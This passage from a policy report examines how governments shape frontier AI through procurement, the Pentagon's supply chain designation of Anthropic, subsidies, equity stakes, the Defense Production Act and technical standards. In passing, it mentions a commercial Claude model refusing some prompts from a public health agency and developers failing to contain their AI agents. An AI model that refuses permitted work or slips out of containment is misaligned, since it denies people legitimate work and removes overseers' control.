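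The clause also affects developers who never sign a contract with GSA. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that a contractor remains responsible even when it does not control the underlying model. A small company that builds a document tool on another company's model will therefore need the model's developer to promise timely information about changes and incidents. It is doubtful that the developer will agree, because it may have thousands of larger customers.

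Industry lobbying softened the text. The June 2026 draft required a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" free of "ideological dogmas", and the final version replaced this with the duty to make reasonable efforts. GSA also dropped an early proposal that would have let the government use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose", according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). That wording closely resembles the demand that had just caused a public fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

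### The fight over "all lawful uses"

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and make Claude available to the military and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI-controlled weapons kill without a human decision.

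Anthropic gave a different reason for each refusal. It thought AI allowed forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so "lawful" was too weak a limit. It also thought Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons on its own.

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the provision. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

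The next afternoon President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The Treasury, the State Department and others soon began cutting off access.

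Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, called the company "hostile". The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close here" on the latest contract draft, but the two sides never signed it.

### Two statutes and two courts

The Pentagon based the designation on two procurement laws. One, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, gives an excluded company 60 days from notice to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed a case there on 9 March and challenged the designation under the other law in a California district court the same day. The two cases have had different results so far.

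| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 (the 2018 Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, "or otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | Injunction against the Pentagon, 26 March | Refusal to suspend the designation, 8 April |
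| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September |

Judge Rita Lin's March injunction in California blocked the president's directive, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation, but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means. Two weeks later, the D.C. Circuit left the section 4713 designation in place. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), and agreed to hear the case quickly. But they thought a financial risk to one company mattered less than keeping judges out of military purchasing during an armed conflict, as Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported.

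In August Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a chance to respond. She also found that open disagreement about contract terms was nothing like the covert sabotage that section 3252 is meant to prevent. The Pentagon had worked with Anthropic under the same restrictions for two years and raised no supply chain concern until the argument became public. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order to contractors to cut all commercial ties.

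On 3 September Michael said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) presented this as defiance of the court. Michael's statement was at least partly correct, because Lin's ruling had not affected the section 4713 designation.

The D.C. Circuit then upheld that designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic manipulates its product by training restrictions into Claude, even if the company means no harm. The definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower statute but disagreed with her about motive, finding that the Pentagon had acted because of the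 contract dispute, not Anthropic's advocacy. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, as the words around it do.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. But three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare.

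The Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The September ruling does not bar other agencies from buying Claude. In December Anthropic opened its Mythos 5.2 model to approved public-sector cybersecurity teams through Amazon's cloud service for the US government, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Anthropic sets the eligibility rules and verifies the agencies' teams itself.

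### The best argument on each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that an army cannot depend on a tool whose maker decides which lawful orders it will carry out. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, calls this the "operational uncertainty" of a critical supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to either restriction. A commander under attack can't wait for an answer. The problem is worse if the restriction is part of the model's training, because users cannot simply switch it off and testing cannot rule out a refusal at a bad moment. In a similar case on a smaller scale, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025.

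Anthropic's best argument is that the Pentagon could have protected itself by buying from someone else. The company had repeatedly offered to help move the military to another supplier. It could not see what the military asked Claude, and could not alter or switch off a model already installed on Pentagon systems. Hegseth said that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. On this view, the designation punished Anthropic heavily while adding little protection. In its petition to the full court, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

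The Pentagon replied that ending its own contracts would not stop other contractors from building Claude into what they sell. That is a gap, but Lin pointed out that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontractors and that Michael's memo had not mentioned the problem. The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon and accepted that it could prefer a "clean break" to a slow review of each system.

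The Pentagon seems right that it should not have to use Claude in weapons on Anthropic's terms. But it can reject those terms without labelling the company a security risk, and the government's own behaviour makes that label hard to believe. Hegseth threatened to declare the company essential and threatened to declare it dangerous in the same meeting. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos model by April.

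The D.C. Circuit's reading could apply far beyond this dispute. The National Law Review suggests that it would cover a software company that can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so by the same reasoning almost any of them could qualify as a supply chain risk if officials also found that excluding it was necessary for national security.

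### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of Hegseth's announcement. OpenAI says the Pentagon may use the company's models for "all lawful purposes", but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. After criticism, the two sides added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also kept control of its safety systems and runs the models in the cloud, with the involvement of employees with security clearances.

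On paper, OpenAI's terms appear close to what Anthropic wanted, but their limit on weapons mostly repeats existing law and policy, while Anthropic wanted limits that would apply even to lawful uses. Amodei, whose company OpenAI had just replaced, called OpenAI's protections "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. OpenAI has published only extracts of the contract, so outsiders can't determine whether he is right.

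xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems a few days earlier. None of these companies faced a designation. A developer planning its next negotiation could reasonably conclude that it is safer to agree to the Pentagon's wording and look for protection in technical safeguards.

### A purchase outside the United States

Poland's purchase of an American military AI system shows what a customer worried about dependence asks for. On 27 November 2026 its defence ministry signed a five-year deal worth about $300 million for Maven, Palantir's battlefield analysis software. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* reports that, according to the defence minister, the Polish armed forces will keep all the servers and data. Keeping the servers stops the supplier from taking the data away, but it doesn't enable Poland to write updates or make the software easy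 to replace after five years. Palantir does not train frontier models, but a government buying one would face the same issue.

The minister also said that no European company could offer the same capabilities. That weakened Poland's position, since a customer with no alternative can't credibly threaten to leave. The Pentagon, by contrast, could reject Anthropic's terms because several competitors were ready to take the work.

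The EU has published voluntary model contract clauses for civilian public bodies that buy AI. A fuller version for high-risk systems covers risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. A city council without AI lawyers can copy the clauses into a contract, but suppliers don't have to accept them.

### Does purchasing raise safety standards?

Government purchasing raises the standards that the government cares about as a customer. American agencies want protected data, secure systems and accurate answers, and the GSA clause pushes suppliers toward providing them. A company that builds better incident reporting for the government may well use it for all its customers, since extending it costs little.

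GSA wants notice within a week when a supplier weakens its safeguards, while the Pentagon excluded a supplier that refused to remove two restrictions on the Pentagon's own conduct. In a brief supporting a rehearing, 17 former national security officials argued that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. So far, no developer is known to have removed a safeguard out of fear of exclusion, but the incentive to do so is clear enough.

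Contracts are a poor substitute for law when the danger is the government's own use of AI. An agency that wants to conduct mass surveillance will not write a clause against it, and if a supplier insists on one, the agency can look for another. A statute could set the same limit for every agency and developer, so no company would lose business by respecting it.

Contracts also do little to protect the wider public. They generally cover the model the government buys, not a more capable one the developer keeps for its own research. Officials can waive terms in private, and people harmed by the model usually have no right to enforce the contract.

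## Public funding, computing power and ownership

Besides buying AI, governments pay for research, build computing centres, offer land and electricity, cut taxes and buy shares in technology companies. They can attach conditions to any of this support, as they can to contracts. So far the conditions have mostly concerned location, jobs and national control, with little to do with the safety of frontier models. The leading developers can raise far more money from private investors than any government offers them.

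### What governments give and what they can ask for

| Support | What the state can ask in return | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Research grants | The recipient does the proposed work and reports on it | Awards under the US Genesis Mission |
| Public computing centres | Rules on who uses the machines and for what | The EU's planned gigafactories |
| Land, power and permits | Conditions on the site and how it operates | Data centres on US Energy Department land |
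| Tax relief | Usually just a qualifying investment | Immediate write-offs for equipment |
| Loans and guarantees | Financial terms, with early repayment after a breach | A $1 billion US loan to restart a Three Mile Island reactor, whose power Microsoft will buy |
| Equity | Votes, board seats or vetoes, if the deal includes them | The US stake in Intel |

Tax relief gives officials the least control, because no official reviews what a company will train on the chips it buys. In July 2025 Congress again let companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. At the federal rate of 21%, a profitable company that buys $10 billion of chips saves $2.1 billion in tax in the first year. Under the ordinary five-year schedule, it would save $420 million that year and the rest later.

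A loan guarantee would give the state much more control, because the state could lose a great deal of money and would want a say in how the borrower behaved. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief suggested a federal "backstop" to make it cheaper to finance chips. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI, and Sam Altman said the company did not want guarantees for its data centres.

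### How much governments spend

The main American programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. According to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and similar help.

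Very little of this money goes to frontier developers. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) lists 278 awards from a $293 million call. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87 and companies 19. The largest award is $60 million for nuclear energy. Graham (2026) reported in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* that the department added $159 million in second-phase awards in October. The programme depends on frontier developers more than they depend on it, because its researchers use models that industry partners supply.

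Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work in three of the department's offices. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about the Senate amount on computing and infrastructure every four or five days.

China set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan in January 2025, and it also has a 344 billion yuan fund for semiconductors. Local governments, state banks and state-owned telecoms companies also pay for computing, so the state's role is larger than these two funds. The United Kingdom set aside £2 billion in 2025 to spend on its AI plan over several years, and has promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh.

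| Scheme | Public money | Rough value in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| US Genesis Mission | Over $5 billion | 5 billion |
| EU gigafactories | Up to €10 billion, half from member states | 12 billion |
| China's national AI fund | 60 billion yuan | 8 billion |
| UK AI plan | £2 billion | 3 billion |

The four schemes add up to about $28 billion over several years. OpenAI alone raised $122 billion in March 2026, and about $11 billion more in November, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned capital spending of roughly $650 billion for the year, much of it on AI data centres. The comparison is rough because the table leaves out chip subsidies and tax relief, but private spending would still be larger even if public funding were several times as high.

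Public computing centres can produce respectable models, though not frontier ones. In September 2025 Swiss public universities released Apertus, which they had trained on a state-funded supercomputer. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, so by the rule of thumb in the first section its training took

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations,

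or about a sixteenth of California's threshold.

### The conditions on Europe's gigafactories

The EU's planned AI gigafactories show in detail what a government asks for in return for its money. EuroHPC, the joint body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, wants private consortia to build up to seven large computing centres. It will not pay for construction directly. Instead it promises to buy computing time for five years, so that the consortia have one reliable customer when they look for investors. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) set out two sizes:

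| | Medium (four sites) | Large (three sites) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum chips at first, in H100 equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU payment in the first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Largest further EU payment | €400 million | €800 million |

Member states must at least match the EU's contribution. Each EU payment is also capped at 17% of what the consortium spends on computing equipment, so a large site would have to spend at least €5.9 billion on equipment to receive the full €1 billion.

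Most of the conditions are about keeping control in Europe:

- The site must be in an EU member state, and a company under European control must coordinate the project.
- The centre's core operational data must stay in the EU, out of reach of foreign courts and governments.
- The operator must screen everyone who wants to use the machines. A public oversight body must approve access for any foreign organisation that might threaten the EU's security or strategic interests.
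- The same body must approve major changes of ownership.
- The project must comply with the AI Act and with data protection law.

A large American cloud company could still rent part of a gigafactory and run its share without following the rules on data and jurisdiction. User screening would also cover its customers.

The safety condition adds little, since the AI Act already applies to any developer that sells a powerful model in Europe. The screening could be more useful, because an operator that knows who is renting tens of thousands of chips could tell regulators about a large training run before the model exists. Officials have few other ways to check what developers declare. But the rules direct the screening at foreign threats, so a European company with a dangerous project might pass easily if its ownership raised no foreign concerns.

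These conditions matter only if somebody builds the centres. In October, EuroHPC moved the first deadline for bids from 12 November 2026 to 3 December after receiving none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Bidders often file at the last moment, so the lack of bids alone was not a sign of failure. EuroHPC then gave bidders for the medium sites until 4 February 2027 because some governments had not finished their budgets (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). Bidders for the large sites now have until 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

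Several groups are preparing bids, including one led by Telefónica and a Nordic and Baltic group that includes Telia and Nokia. Deutsche Telekom is still wary of the economics, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* (2026). Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports industry complaints that few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models, and that only €1 billion of the EU's €5 billion is available now. The €1 billion matches the tender's four payments of €100 million and three of €200 million. The other €4 billion depends on an EU budget for 2028 to 2034 that politicians have not yet agreed on.

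If all seven sites reached their minimum size, they would have the equivalent of 600,000 H100s between them. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading American developers, had about that much computing power at the end of 2025.

### Why electricity gives more control than money

A developer will accept a condition on government support if meeting it costs less than the support is worth compared with the next best offer. Suppose a government lends a developer $1 billion at two percentage points below the market rate. The developer saves $20 million a year and will refuse any condition that costs more than that.

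By comparison, the site of 100,000 H100s described earlier needs about 140 megawatts. If the owner rented out each chip for $2 an hour, 80% of the time, the site would bring in about $1.4 billion a year before costs. A government that can connect the site to the grid a year sooner is therefore offering something worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In exchange, the owner might agree to outside security inspections costing $50 million. Private investors cannot easily make a competing offer.

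Governments already impose conditions on data centres, though mostly to protect the grid. Under a 2025 Texas law, the grid operator can cut off new large users in an emergency. Ireland's regulator requires new data centres to provide enough generation or storage to match their demand. Virginia exempts data centre operators from sales tax on equipment if they invest at least $150 million and, in most places, create 50 well-paid jobs. China has used subsidies to support its chipmakers. In late 2025 Reuters reported that officials had told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, and the *Financial Times* reported that some local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips.

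In January 2025 US President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal sites for frontier AI data centres, on condition that the companies meet security standards, supply new clean power and buy some American-made chips. President Trump revoked that order in July 2025 and replaced it with one that speeds up permits for large data centres. The Energy Department is still offering land at four of its sites, so a future administration could restore such conditions for new leases without a new law.

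Permits have limits. A developer refused by one county can try the next, or supply its own power. Elon Musk's xAI ran its first Memphis data centre partly on gas turbines, and the county did not grant an air permit for 15 of them until July 2025, about a year after the first turbines arrived. Local officials also know much more about water, noise and electricity than about the risks of AI models. And the company that applies for the permit is often a cloud provider or a property developer, which may not know what its tenants will train, so a condition on the building would have to bind the tenants as well.

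A permit gives officials the most leverage before construction. Once a data centre is running and thousands of customers depend on it, officials will hesitate to close it over a breach unrelated to electricity.

### Government shares in technology companies

For decades the US government supported industry with grants and tax incentives and generally avoided owning shares, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*. That changed in 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, tracks deals in which the government takes a stake in a company. By July 2026 it had counted 30, worth $26.7 billion, of which the Commerce Department had announced 17.

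The best-known deal is with the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government agreed to take almost 10% of the company in exchange for $8.9 billion in subsidies it had not yet paid. Reports that give the figure as $11.1 billion include $2.2 billion that Intel had already received. The government got no seat on the board. It can buy another 5% if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories, as SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* explains.

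When the government became a shareholder in Intel, it gained a claim on the company's value but kept fewer conditions on its conduct. Fortune (2026) reported that the new deal removed terms in the earlier grant that had let officials recover money and share in profits under some circumstances. The Cato Institute's *The Government’s Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* (2026) opposes the policy but reports that Intel's share price rose more than sixfold in ten months.

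A government can gain substantial control over a company through a very small stake. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the US government received a "golden share", which carries almost no ownership but lets it veto plant closures and other major decisions. China has used a similar method with ByteDance, which makes the Doubao chatbot. In 2021, a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. A golden share in an AI developer could in principle let a government veto the release of a model or the publication of its weights.

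### Proposals for stakes in frontier developers

The American government is not known to own shares in any frontier AI developer. The Cato Institute counted 31 federal deals in steel, minerals, semiconductors, nuclear power, rocket motors and quantum computing, but none with a developer of AI models.

Other governments have invested through funds and companies they control. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, put $3 billion into xAI in February 2026. MGX of Abu Dhabi, which the emirate's sovereign fund Mubadala helped found, joined OpenAI's November funding round, according to Habertürk's *OpenAI'ın değeri 1,25 trilyon dolar oldu* (2026). Singapore's and Qatar's sovereign funds have bought shares in Anthropic. These are minority stakes, and none is known to give the investor a say over how the developer trains or releases its models. The investors may still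 gain informal influence, since a developer that expects to need more money has a reason to keep them happy.

In summer 2026, senior US officials and large AI companies held early talks about the companies voluntarily giving the government shares (Thubron, 2026, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*). Trump said the public might receive "pieces" of AI companies. Sam Altman had first raised the idea with him in 2025.

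In July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was discussing giving the US government a 5% stake. Altman wanted other leading developers to give the same share (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). A public fund would hold the shares and might pay dividends to citizens, as Alaska's oil fund does. Creating it would probably require an act of Congress. Anthropic was reportedly not part of the talks, and has suggested paying citizens from a tax on AI companies instead (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake*). Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to take 50% of the companies and seats on their boards (Chivers, 2026, *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*). No deal is publicly known to have followed.

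A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth $62.5 billion at the company's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, more than twice the announced value of all thirty deals that CFR counted. But a passive stake of that size would not let the government stop a training run or delay a release.

A public stake in OpenAI might make officials more reluctant to regulate it. If a safety order reduced the company's value by a fifth, the public fund would lose $12.5 billion, and citizens expecting a dividend would notice. Critics of the plan have warned that the government would be both shareholder and regulator. The conflict would be worse if the government owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, since every decision against Anthropic would look like help for its own investment. Equal stakes in every developer would remove that bias, but the government would still benefit from high profits across the industry.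 A tax like the one Anthropic proposes would create a weaker form of the same conflict, because governments also want their tax revenue to grow.

Shares would give the public a good claim on the profits of AI, but a narrow veto with no financial stake would be a better method of control.

### Directing a company without owning it

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the strongest American law for directing private companies. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes several of the Act's powers that people often confuse. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used only the power to collect information. Another part lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other orders, make a company accept a contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence.

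What Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth could have achieved with his February 2026 threat to use the Act against Anthropic depends on what he demanded:

| Demand | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Serve the Pentagon before other customers | Well established and routine |
| Supply Claude without the contract's limits on use | Uncertain, though the Act's broad wording helps the government |
| Retrain Claude to remove its restrictions | Harder to defend, because this looks like a new product |

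The main question is whether the government can make a company provide something it doesn't already sell. Some agencies have assumed it can, but the Act does not clearly grant that power, and its regulations normally let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that it did not supply a Claude without limits, and the Pentagon could have replied that it wanted the same model on different terms.

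Ordering a company to retrain a model would also raise a free speech question, because the government would be making the company build a model that expresses values it rejects. Courts have not settled whether training a model counts as protected expression. The company would probably obey under protest and ask a judge to urgently suspend the order, since refusing can be a crime.

As Lawfare reported, the administration apparently dropped the threat and used the supply chain risk designation instead, so no court considered any of this. Rozenshtein had pointed out that a credible threat could change a company's behaviour without an order, but this one did not change Anthropic's.

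The Defense Production Act also allows competitors to make voluntary agreements for national defence, under government supervision and with some protection from competition law. This provision could be more useful for AI safety than the Act's compulsory powers. In June 2026 Trump invoked it to deal with bottlenecks in munitions production, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. If frontier developers trusted the officials supervising them, they could use the same procedure to share details of dangerous weaknesses, or perhaps to agree on a common pause before a risky kind of training, which competition law might otherwise discourage.

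These powers also depend on Congress, which must periodically renew most of the Act. When Rozenshtein wrote, the latest extension ran through September 2026. Grabow (2026) objects in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. Anyone who wants Congress to add AI powers to the Act will have to answer that objection.

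### The case for a state-led project

Some writers think governments should, or inevitably will, take charge of frontier AI themselves. The best-known argument is in *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He forecasts that AI systems will soon be able to do AI research, which could take them from human level to far beyond it within about a year. During that year, the leading model's weights and training methods would have enormous military value, and he thinks no start-up could protect them from Chinese intelligence services. He also thinks a private chief executive should not command such power. He argues that a government project would have a chain of command and could delay a dangerous step without worrying about a competitor's product launch.

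Aschenbrenner expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. Developers and cloud providers might form a joint venture that works for the government much as Lockheed Martin does, so the government would not need to buy the companies.

Events have supported the first half of this forecast better than the second. Officials became alarmed once a model could break into important systems, and the Pentagon objected to a private company setting limits on military use. But the government responded by restricting Anthropic's models and hiring its competitors. The Genesis Mission, which supporters have compared to the Manhattan Project, is a science programme that uses commercial models. Aschenbrenner could still be right, but no agency has announced a plan to train a frontier model, and Congress has refused to provide much smaller sums than that would take. At its recent rate of spending,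 Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure alone, about 85 times what the Senate draft allows for Genesis.

Buying the developers would be even harder. The Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, and OpenAI's November valuation is five sixths of the record $1.5 trillion defence budget the administration wants. A joint venture would avoid most of that cost, though its members would still need a reason to join.

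The security argument is also less straightforward than it looked in 2024. OpenAI was slow to notice the Hugging Face break-in, which casts doubt on developers' ability to guard their own systems. But if Senator Mark Warner's account of what Mythos did to the National Security Agency's classified systems is accurate, moving a model to a government facility would not necessarily make it safe.

### Gradual control without a takeover

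In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Cheng and Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis predicted that the government would gain control of AI companies gradually, choosing from many smaller measures as its security concerns grew. It might supervise a developer's security, restrict its partners or influence its management while the company stayed in private hands. They argued that full nationalisation would create too many legal and political problems and would damage the companies' ability to innovate.

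Within six months in 2026, the US government excluded Anthropic from military work, created a review of new models, used an export order to switch off two models, and chose the first customers for a third, all without owning any of the companies involved.

Still, "gradual" suggests a steadier process than that year's abrupt orders and reversals. These measures gave officials a great deal of power over particular releases but almost none over training, internal research or company management. The "soft nationalization" forecast is also so broad that almost any increase in government involvement would confirm it. A better test would be whether government control lasts and accumulates. By December 2026 the supply chain designation and the voluntary review were still in place, but the export controls on Anthropic's models were gone.

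Officials who gain control through private letters and telephone calls also face less democratic oversight than they would in a national project. Congress would have to approve the money for such a project and could question the people running it, but nobody votes on informal control, and the public may not learn what the government can already do.

### The case against a single project

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined the opposite danger in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) It compared one centralised project with several on three points:

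1. **Racing.** A merger would end the race between Western developers, but might alarm China and speed up the race with it.
2. **Security.** One project would be easier to defend with government help, but would also attract more determined spies.
3. **Power.** One project would leave whoever controlled it with far fewer outside checks.

Forethought found the first two effects uncertain and the third clearly bad, and tentatively opposed centralising.

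China might have reason to fear a project that merged the five leading American developers. By Epoch AI's estimates, they together had the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, 3.6 times as many as OpenAI alone. Much of that capacity serves customers, but a merged project could use it for a single training run or a vast number of experiments. The government might use the extra speed to build a longer lead and then slow down for safety. But officials in Beijing could not count on that, and they might respond by taking more risks with their own models.

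The events of 2026 strengthen the argument about power. Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use at least became public, and judges examined how the government had treated the company. In a state-run project, the same objection might have been an employee's memo that nobody outside ever saw. Competition was only a partial check: customers elsewhere could keep using Claude, but the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers.

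A classified project would also be less open. The public learned of the July break-ins because the developers disclosed them. Such a project might have kept its own incidents secret, perhaps for good security reasons.

The summer's events also showed a disadvantage of keeping several projects. Within a few months, at least two companies made serious mistakes in containing their agents while competing to release the next model first. A single project could have stopped all testing until it found the cause. The government could achieve some of this by requiring every developer to meet the same containment standards and ordering a joint pause after a serious incident, but it has no clear legal power to do either.

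The two choices also differ in how easily a government can reverse them. Congress could still merge the developers in 2028 if their rivalry became too dangerous. Splitting one secret project back into five independent companies would be much harder, especially if the officials in charge did not want to give up control.

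## Technical standards, audits and voluntary commitments

A government can't require every developer to contain its models equally well until somebody writes down what good containment means. Experts do this in a technical standard, an agreed document on how to make, test or manage something. Most standards are voluntary, and the bodies that write them can't punish anyone. A standard gains legal force when a legislature, regulator, customer, insurer or judge relies on it.

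### How a standard gains force

The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are national standards bodies. A member proposes a subject, and a working group of experts writes a draft. The members comment on the draft and then vote. It passes if at least two thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

Developing a standard usually takes about three years. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so a standard that prescribed particular tests could be obsolete by the time it was published. Committees tend to prescribe procedures instead, such as assessing risks and recording the results. Procedures last longer, but a developer can follow them carefully and still release a dangerous model.

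| Route | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A law refers to standards | California's SB 53 makes large developers describe how they incorporate national and international standards |
| Presumption of compliance | Regulators presume that a company following the standard has met a legal duty | Harmonised standards under the EU's AI Act |
| Contract | A customer demands compliance | A bank that buys only from suppliers with an ISO certificate |
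| Insurance | An insurer makes compliance a condition of cover | AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents written by an insurance start-up |
| Courts | A judge treats the standard as evidence of reasonable care | Negligence lawsuits |

SB 53 only requires developers to describe their approach to standards, not to follow any particular one. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework. But the Texas law mostly concerns deliberate misuse, not frontier risks.

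Following common industry practice is evidence of reasonable care in court, but does not prove it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios either, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A frontier developer that did only what its competitors did could lose a lawsuit for the same reason.

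Insurers press for standards only to the extent that their own money is at risk, and so far they have not put much at risk. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one source told the newspaper the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the property damage that counts as catastrophic under SB 53.

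### From a recommendation to a fine

A voluntary standard can become a legal duty backed by penalties, as happened with documented risk assessment before release. In January 2023 NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, which recommends but does not require that organisations identify, measure and manage the risks of their AI systems and keep records. The following year the AI Act made it a legal duty to assess and reduce systemic risk, but described that duty only briefly.

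The details come from a voluntary code of practice that independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a developer must complete four steps before putting a model on the market:

1. Identify the systemic risks, starting from a list in the Code.
2. Analyse each one by testing the model, modelling how harm could occur and estimating its likelihood and severity.
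3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they are not, add safeguards and start again.

The developer records all this in a Model Report, which must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can see what the model did as well as how it scored.

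For a model released on Monday, 3 May 2027, the main deadlines would be:

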